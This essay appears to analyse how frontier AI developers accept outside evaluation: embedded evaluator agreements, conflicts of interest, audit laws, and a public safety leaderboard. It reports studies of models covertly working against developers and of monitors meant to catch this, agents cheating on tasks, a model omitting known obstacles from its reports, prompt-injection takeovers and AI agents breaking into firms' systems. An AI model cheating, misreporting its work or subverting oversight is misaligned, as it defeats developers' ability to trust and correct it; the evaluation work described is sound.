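Without the time limit on the redaction process, a company could delay an awkward report by reviewing it indefinitely. The letter doesn't include an expiry date for the redactions themselves, but developers and evaluators could agree on one. Some secrets lose their commercial value quickly when leads at the frontier last less than four months. An unreleased model's benchmark scores could help a rival plan its next launch today, but would be nearly useless once both companies had released newer models. A training method might stay valuable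 for longer. An expiry date would let a company protect both without withholding the evidence permanently.

Faculty doesn't appear to meet the condition about other business. Anthropic and Faculty's owner, Accenture, have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Faculty might still do honest work, but Accenture has a lot to lose if its relationship with Anthropic breaks down.

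Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the people who wrote these conditions also have conflicts of interest. Many of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Bak-Coleman traces how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and how staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Page Hedley, who runs a forum member called Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later led the AI programme at one of the charities. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would accept a similar arrangement for oil or tobacco companies.

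His test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. His evidence shows connections but not that any of them changed a finding. He argues, however, that public trust depends on the structure as well as on individual conduct. It isn't obvious which way donations would bias a report, since a donor with shares in an AI company might prefer a reassuring one and a donor who fears human extinction might prefer an alarming one.

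Tom's Hardware reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropies and public bodies. The letter's minimum conditions allow this as long as METR discloses and manages its conflicts. A better source of money is hard to find. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Payment from the developers would create a far more direct conflict than any Bak-Coleman found.

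### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a laboratory that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase. Each organisation has a separate job, according to the announcements, which thezvi quotes at length.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI testing whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo gets relevant code and data, along with training results that include the model's reasoning and rewards. The team can also question unfinished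 versions of the models. Competitors would want this material, so OpenAI is taking a risk by sharing it.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it also plans to publish what it learns.

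Measured against the evaluators' letter, the agreements look like this:

| | What the letter requires | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment, oversight and safeguards | Four specific projects. Apollo's covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
| Duration | Not specified | Four months for Apollo. Six weeks for Transluce, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
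| Staff contact | Candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff | Apollo can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others |
| Internal messages | The same relevant systems that senior risk-assessment staff use | No access to Slack, where employees talk to each other |
| Redaction | A process with a time limit, only to protect a short list of interests | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

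OpenAI does best on the variety condition, which the table leaves out, because it chose four organisations with different skills. But their jobs hardly overlap, so they will have few chances to disagree about the same evidence. Goodfire's independence is also less clear than the others'. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work.

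The most important gap in scope is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest is the second assessment planned with Transluce, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Protecting trade secrets can't explain the gap, because Apollo will see reasoning and rewards from training, which a rival could use, while nobody is assigned to find out whether staff skip required tests, which a rival could hardly use. Legal risk might explain it, since California was suing OpenAI over its safety practices. Another possible explanation is that a company finds it easier to let outsiders criticise its models than its managers.

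The rules on talking to staff are tight. If an employee without approval approaches Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a fair reason for this, since an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. But internal messages are one of the best ways to confirm an employee's story, and the assessors can't read them. An employee who knows that a manager overruled a failed test would have to let OpenAI know about the conversation, and Apollo would then have to ask OpenAI to confirm the account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but readers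 wouldn't learn what was missing.

Even so, these terms are better than the ones outsiders had in the summer. Six people working for four months put in roughly 500 days of work, compared with 18 for the three people who spent six days investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, whereas the evaluators in the summer pilot couldn't independently disclose that anything had been redacted. Transluce has worse terms because it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the models outsiders know least about.

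### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Few people outside OpenAI consider this employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said talking to staff matters because they tell an evaluator what it has missed. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were reasonable if they lead to broader ones.

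OpenAI partly conceded the point about METR, writing in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's own proposal for assessing alignment. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR had suggested in October that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine also objected that OpenAI can often approve each member of a research team and gave each assessor different terms. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic, but the assessors' own announcements support its main complaints.

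OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a way to get company statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro reported that OpenAI also tied the programme to its commitments under the White House accord on superintelligence, which doesn't specify how such reviews should work. thezvi noted that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger promise of September 12.

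The lack of standards is a reason to start carefully, and Apollo itself called its pilot an ambitious first step. But the lack of standards doesn't explain the gap between the promise and the agreements. Amodei had described workable terms in September, and Anthropic had put most of them into practice a month before OpenAI announced its own. If Anthropic could tolerate sharing that much with METR, OpenAI would need to explain why its secrets require stricter limits.

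### Three dismissals

In the weeks before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated the company's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

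Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that the company would "cut corners on safety behind closed doors" as a result. According to thezvi, in the week he left, Balesni had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in their access and had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Altman had already promised far more access than the auditors were negotiating for.

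OpenAI disputed this account of its motives. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them, and within weeks it announced four agreements. These agreements count against the idea that the company wanted to avoid evaluators altogether, but have less bearing on whether it wanted to stop its staff from speaking freely to them.

Both accounts could be true. An employee who tells an evaluator something outside the agreed scope may well break a confidentiality rule, even if the aim is to improve the evaluation. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified, because neither side has given enough detail about what the three people shared, with whom and under which rules. But if the evaluators had really had an employee's access, telling them about a safety problem would seldom have been a breach, since they could have looked up most of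 the information themselves.

All three former employees regard the November agreements as a retreat. Korbak called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". They have reason to be bitter, but they know better than most people what the Hugging Face investigators needed.

The dismissals also exposed a weakness in the evaluators' letter, which would protect evaluators from retaliation but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. Employees may need that protection more, because they can lose their jobs for angering OpenAI, whereas an evaluator might lose an invitation.

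### What Anthropic had put in place by December

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction goes too far, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

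Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the embedded evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. OpenAI instead has an approved list for Apollo, and employees need permission to talk. METR's remit at Anthropic also includes the company's practices, which OpenAI's four projects mostly leave out.

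METR's team can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the architecture (network design) of Anthropic's models. The evaluators' letter would let Anthropic withhold customers' data, but not architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally aims to share architectural details after an internal review when there is a strong enough reason. METR has agreed to keep the embedded team's work from its other staff, even researchers on other Anthropic projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets and is less restrictive than a ban on serving two laboratories, since METR as an organisation can still examine OpenAI.

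Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. That is a sensible way to build trust, but it makes SecureBio's future rights depend on Anthropic's opinion of its current work. Anthropic described its partnerships with organisations other than METR, including Faculty, as at an early stage, with more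 limited access and publication rights. It was also in talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic has therefore kept Amodei's promise of publication without editorial control for one organisation so far, METR.

The size of the METR team is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that an employee's access brings an employee's volume of documents, and that a team this small would spend most of its time just keeping up. Large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped that other developers would copy it. I think the access matters more than the size of the team, because more staff would answer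 Krell's objection, but no number of evaluators could make up for a company's refusal to let them look.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and proposed them as one of five principles for legislation. Anthropic took on its obligation under the METR agreement voluntarily, and a legal duty would be much harder to drop if a report hurt the company.

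As of November 23, METR's list of publications included two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, dated October 20 and November 5, but nothing labelled as the embedded team's work. So METR has not yet had an obvious occasion to use its freedom from a veto to publish a finding that Anthropic would rather keep out of print. Redactions may matter more than vetoes, as they did when METR reported on Anthropic's faster progress.

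## When does competition lead developers to accept scrutiny?

Anthropic let METR's staff into its offices during a close race, though no law required it to. Competition can push a developer towards scrutiny when the customers, investors or researchers it competes for want evidence that it is careful. A bank choosing between two equally capable AI agents may prefer the one an outsider has checked. Investors may pay more for a company that is less likely to have an expensive accident, and researchers who worry about AI can choose an employer that lets outsiders see its work.

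One company's offer can also pressure the others. Sam Altman matched Dario Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators the same day, and 17 days later six companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, said they would use outside auditors. But a promise is easy to match, and OpenAI's eventual agreements gave evaluators much less access than Anthropic gave METR.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. Applied to outside scrutiny, they are:

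- High trust: the developer expects its rivals to accept scrutiny too.
- Shared upside: it gains a lot if everyone accepts.
- Low exposure: it loses little if it accepts and its rivals refuse.
- Low advantage: it gains little by refusing when its rivals accept.
- Shared downside: it does badly if everyone refuses.

An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a developer and its one rival both face the following payoffs:

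| | The rival accepts scrutiny | The rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer accepts | 6 | 0 |
| The developer refuses | 7 | 2 |

Refusing pays better whatever the rival does, so both refuse and get 2 each, although both would get 6 if they accepted.

Now suppose that customers reward a company for accepting scrutiny, and that this reward is worth 1.5. The developer gets 7.5 by accepting if the rival accepts, which beats 7, and 1.5 if the rival refuses, which is still worse than 2. If the rival accepts with probability *p*, the developer should accept when

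7.5*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) > 7*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 0.5.

The developer's choice then depends on what it believes about its rival. If customers' trust were worth 3, the developer would do better to accept scrutiny whatever the rival did.

Some of the obstacles may be mistaken beliefs. Askell and colleagues think that people in AI focus too much on who is ahead and too little on what everyone could gain, and overestimate how much their interests conflict. The structural biologists who overestimated the harm of getting scooped made a similar mistake. Correcting such beliefs would help most if each developer also knew that its rivals had corrected theirs.

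Competition for customers should encourage scrutiny of everyday reliability, such as whether an agent leaks data or fakes its work, more than scrutiny of catastrophic risk, because much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who didn't buy it.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so the other could finish the tests.

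Anthropic and OpenAI each found faults in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, though it judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as Claude. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but got more answers wrong.

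A rival is in some ways a good examiner because it has the expertise and the computing power, doesn't need the other company's money, and benefits from finding flaws. But it also has a motive to exaggerate flaws, and two companies that examine each other might agree to be lenient. Neither problem was obvious here, since Anthropic praised a competitor's model and each company published criticism of the other.

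But neither company risked much. They tested models that anyone could already use, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Neither company examined the other's training records or checked whether the other followed its own safety rules. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow safety testing. The exchange is evidence that close rivals can accept scrutiny when they risk little by it, but it doesn't establish that competition led these two to accept it or that they would accept deeper scrutiny.

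### A public ranking of models that cheat

Some scrutiny doesn't need a developer's consent. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of how AI models behave on its safety tests. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, run each new release on them and publish every result. They keep the questions private so that developers can't train models on them.

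One of the 17 tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. These are some of the results:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
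|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between top and bottom is large enough to matter to a customer. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters he hoped the tracker would start a "race to the top" on safety. It is too early to know whether it will. OpenAI seems to have improved before the tracker existed. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested in the same way, and in November its successor cheated in about 1% of Gray Swan's runs. The comparison is rough because the two organisations used different tests. The improvement may also have come from customers' complaints, bad publicity or OpenAI's own engineering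 needs.

Companies also rank differently on different tests. Google did badly on cheating, but its Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers took control of them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. Each company can therefore advertise the test it did well on. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs a competing ranking of how well safeguards resist attack, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced a hundredfold gap between models.

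A company could also improve its score without becoming much safer. Private questions make this harder, but developers know what kind of behaviour Gray Swan measures and can train their models against the most noticeable cheating. OpenAI disclosed in its system card that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest cheating rate, was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. Both findings can be accurate, but a buyer who read only the ranking would miss the second.

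Gray Swan has commercial ties to companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *Latest News* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its security platform, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. OpenAI came first on cheating, which may raise doubts about Gray Swan's independence. But Google came first on prompt injection, and Nvidia, which helped Gray Swan develop 12 new tests, had the worst prompt injection result. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings.

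### Choosing a lenient examiner

Competition for trust rewards a company for looking careful, which is cheaper than being careful. If a developer can choose its evaluator, it has a reason to choose a lenient one, or to hire several and publicise the most favourable result. Suppose a careless developer has a 20% chance of passing any one evaluation. If it can try five evaluators who judge independently, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This can happen even if every evaluator is honest, because honest evaluators can reach different judgments.

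Evaluators also compete for access to models, and a strict evaluator may lose access to one that accepts worse terms. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before release but received four. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the reduction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators can only decide which terms they have the dignity to refuse.

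AEF-1 makes it harder to pass off a hurried test as a thorough one, because evaluators answer set questions about the conditions of their work and their conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that it requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He imagines an evaluator who co-founded the company he is examining and gave his shares to his sister, who offers him a job there at four times his salary during the evaluation.

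Stricter rules could close most of these gaps, but Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't address examiners' hope of future access. That hope matters much less to an examiner with a legal right to enter.

### What the law requires of everyone

Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California and New York make developers assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, while Illinois also makes them hire an independent third party to check.

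The three laws apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train frontier models. In Europe, the AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet those duties. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary.

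| Rule | Who is covered | What outsiders may see | What happens if a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | Published safety frameworks and model reports. The state also gets reports of serious incidents within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Published safety frameworks. The state gets incident reports within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
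| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | The same kinds of document, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | The Act covers the most powerful models sold in the EU. The code covers only companies that sign it | Regulators get documents and can demand access to a model. The code also provides for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Breaking the Act can cost up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Declining the code carries no fine, but the company must comply some other way |
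| The White House accord | Six companies | An outside auditor examines internal controls. Nothing has to be public | No penalty |

Illinois also gives its officials information that the public doesn't get. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). They must report a serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens someone's life. These duties apply even before a model's release, when outsiders usually know least. The audit provisions include rules on the auditor's access, record-keeping and publishing results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

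The audit's weak point is that developers set their own standards. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the third party audits the developer's compliance, and that each developer writes its own safety framework. A company that promises little therefore has less to comply with. The law may encourage developers to keep existing promises while discouraging ambitious new ones. Before any audit could test it, Anthropic had already withdrawn a promise to pause.

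Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so members of the public can't sue under it. The fines are also small for the largest developers. OpenAI's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $70 billion in September 2026, or $1 million about every seven and a half minutes. At that rate, a European fine of 3% of annual revenue could reach $2.1 billion. Bad publicity may deter a company more than an American fine, particularly if a rival has passed its audit.

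A developer that signs the European code's safety chapter agrees to outside evaluation, but can go without if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. Because evaluators are scarce, the second exception could become a common excuse. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed.

### The White House accord

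Meta did sign the White House accord, which commits it to less. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, to have both an internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator check that monitoring, and to have a committee of independent directors receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

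The accord also leaves the companies free to choose a lenient auditor, because it doesn't settle who picks the auditors or which standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Trump predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord doesn't give any of them a right to inspect a competitor.

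Deadlines came later, on December 3, when the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. According to wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date. If they meet the auditor deadline, all six will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any.

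Rivalry probably explains only part of the accord. AI agents from several companies had recently broken into other firms' systems, and an election was five weeks away. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter rules. She describes the accord as an attempt to avoid new government rules, which gives companies another reason to accept mild scrutiny that may spare them a stricter kind.

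It was still a considerable change for the administration. Officials had distrusted the leading evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### What a common duty changes

If every competitor must submit to the same examination, none falls behind by submitting. In the table of payoffs above, an effective law leaves only two outcomes to compare, one where everyone accepts and gets 6 and one where everyone refuses and gets 2. A company that would never volunteer for scrutiny can therefore sincerely support a law that compels both it and its rivals to accept it.

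How much this helps depends on whether the examination delays a release. An annual audit needn't delay one, so it mainly takes up staff time. The testing Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* could. Qualified third parties would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aeroplane. If every developer had to wait four weeks for the results, a company that was a month ahead would keep its lead.

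This works only if the duty covers all the close competitors. An exempt foreign rival would gain four weeks on all the others. Even among companies the law covers, a shortage of evaluators could create a queue, and a company near the front would gain time on one near the back.

Requiring every developer to accept inspection does not prevent leaks. A company that is ahead loses more from a leak because its rivals can learn more from its training methods than it can from theirs. It may therefore resist deep inspection even after the law has removed the competitive disadvantage of delay, while a company in the middle of the field has less to protect.

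Brundage and colleagues try to reduce this risk by limiting who sees what. Only a few of an auditor's staff might read the most sensitive records, on the developer's premises. If some records were too sensitive even for them, an AI system could analyse those records and give the auditors a summary, though the auditors would then have to trust the system. The developer's board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. The developer could correct factual errors but shouldn't influence the conclusions.

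Readers of a redacted report need to know how much the auditor could establish. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Is it possible yet? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes. It matches the best practice of early 2026 |
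| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine a wider range of systems and decisions | No |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any major deception by the company | No |

If customers and regulators used these levels, a developer couldn't easily present a quick test as equal to a rival's thorough audit. Developers could then compete to reach AAL-2 rather than to announce the most outside partners. Government buyers could require a certain level before signing a contract, and Brundage and colleagues also want insurance to create demand for audits.

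The proposal deals with timing better than Illinois does. An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want a finding to lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stops being true. They propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, new reviews after a major release or accident, and automated monitoring in between. OpenAI went from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 in less than three months, so a yearly report on its models could be out of date for most of the year.

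Several of the proposal's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if governments required audits. That is a reason to look carefully at their case for compulsory audits, but they also propose a body to supervise the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies. The body could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, so an auditor that was lenient with one client would risk losing all its clients.

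### Who pays the evaluators

An auditor whose client can replace it has a financial reason to avoid reporting bad news. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others re-check some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

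The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgment about whether an AI company is careful. But the experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to these incentives, and that companies behave better when auditors are honest. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer hires the auditor.

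AI evaluators have tried to avoid this problem by relying on donations, but these can create conflicts of interest. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Neither company gave it money, and as of November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations. The policy gives funders no editorial control and bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they have a significant financial interest.

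Transluce now examines OpenAI, and Anthropic employees donated about five times as much to it as OpenAI employees did, so a critic could suspect it of being too harsh on OpenAI. Publishing the percentage each group gave lets readers judge for themselves, and few companies would gain from attacking an evaluator for a tie it had already disclosed.

Other ties don't involve donations. METR gets free use of AI models and has worked from a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Some people at METR also have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Accenture evaluates Anthropic and also helps Anthropic sell its tools to businesses. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British company that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had previous contact with the companies they examine.

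Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A levy on all large developers, spent by a public body on auditors it chooses, would closely resemble the arrangement in Gujarat. The levy would have to be required by law, because a company could stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a bad report.

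### Lobbying, and the burden on small companies

Anthropic has asked for compulsory scrutiny more openly than its main rival. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that disclosure is no longer enough now that the dangers have become clear. This position is consistent with sincere concern about safety, but it would also suit a company that already pays for such checks, since a law would impose similar costs on its competitors.

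OpenAI's record is more mixed. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". But Axios reported that Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat compulsory audits in other states, including Massachusetts. Bores is a critic of the industry, and Axios gave no details of the lobbying. If he is right, OpenAI supported common disclosure rules but resisted common audit requirements, which could expose its secrets or embarrass it.

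Opponents of compulsory audits argue that the audits protect large companies from smaller competitors. Some audit costs, such as collecting records and setting up secure access, aren't much lower for a small company. If an audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, while one with $70 billion would spend less than 0.01%.

The Illinois law mostly avoids this problem because a company becomes a "large frontier developer" only when its annual revenue passes $500 million, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. The objection applies more to Amodei's proposal, which uses computing power to decide which companies it covers and so could include a start-up with few customers. Even so, a company with enough money to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested.

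Exempting companies by revenue creates a different gap, because a model's danger doesn't depend on how much its developer earns. A well-funded laboratory could train an extremely capable model, sell nothing while it worked towards AGI, and never have to undergo an audit in Illinois.

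## Can rivals verify each other's restraint without exposing their secrets?

Audits are mostly meant to reassure customers and the public, but a promise to slow down also has to convince the other developers, who lose the most if somebody breaks it. Suppose two companies agree to halve their pace for a year and one secretly continues at full speed. At the recent trend of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the cheater gains about seven points on the honest company, more than the five by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record. A company will slow down only if it expects to learn of cheating in time to respond, and from a source it trusts. The Chinese government, for instance, wouldn't trust METR's account of what Anthropic was doing.

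### The request for a way to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that their companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may then need to buy time, they argued, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

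The statement had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and more than 1,300 a week after publication, according to Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *STATEMENT* (2026). Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signers wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which made signing easier for people who disagree about how dangerous AI is.

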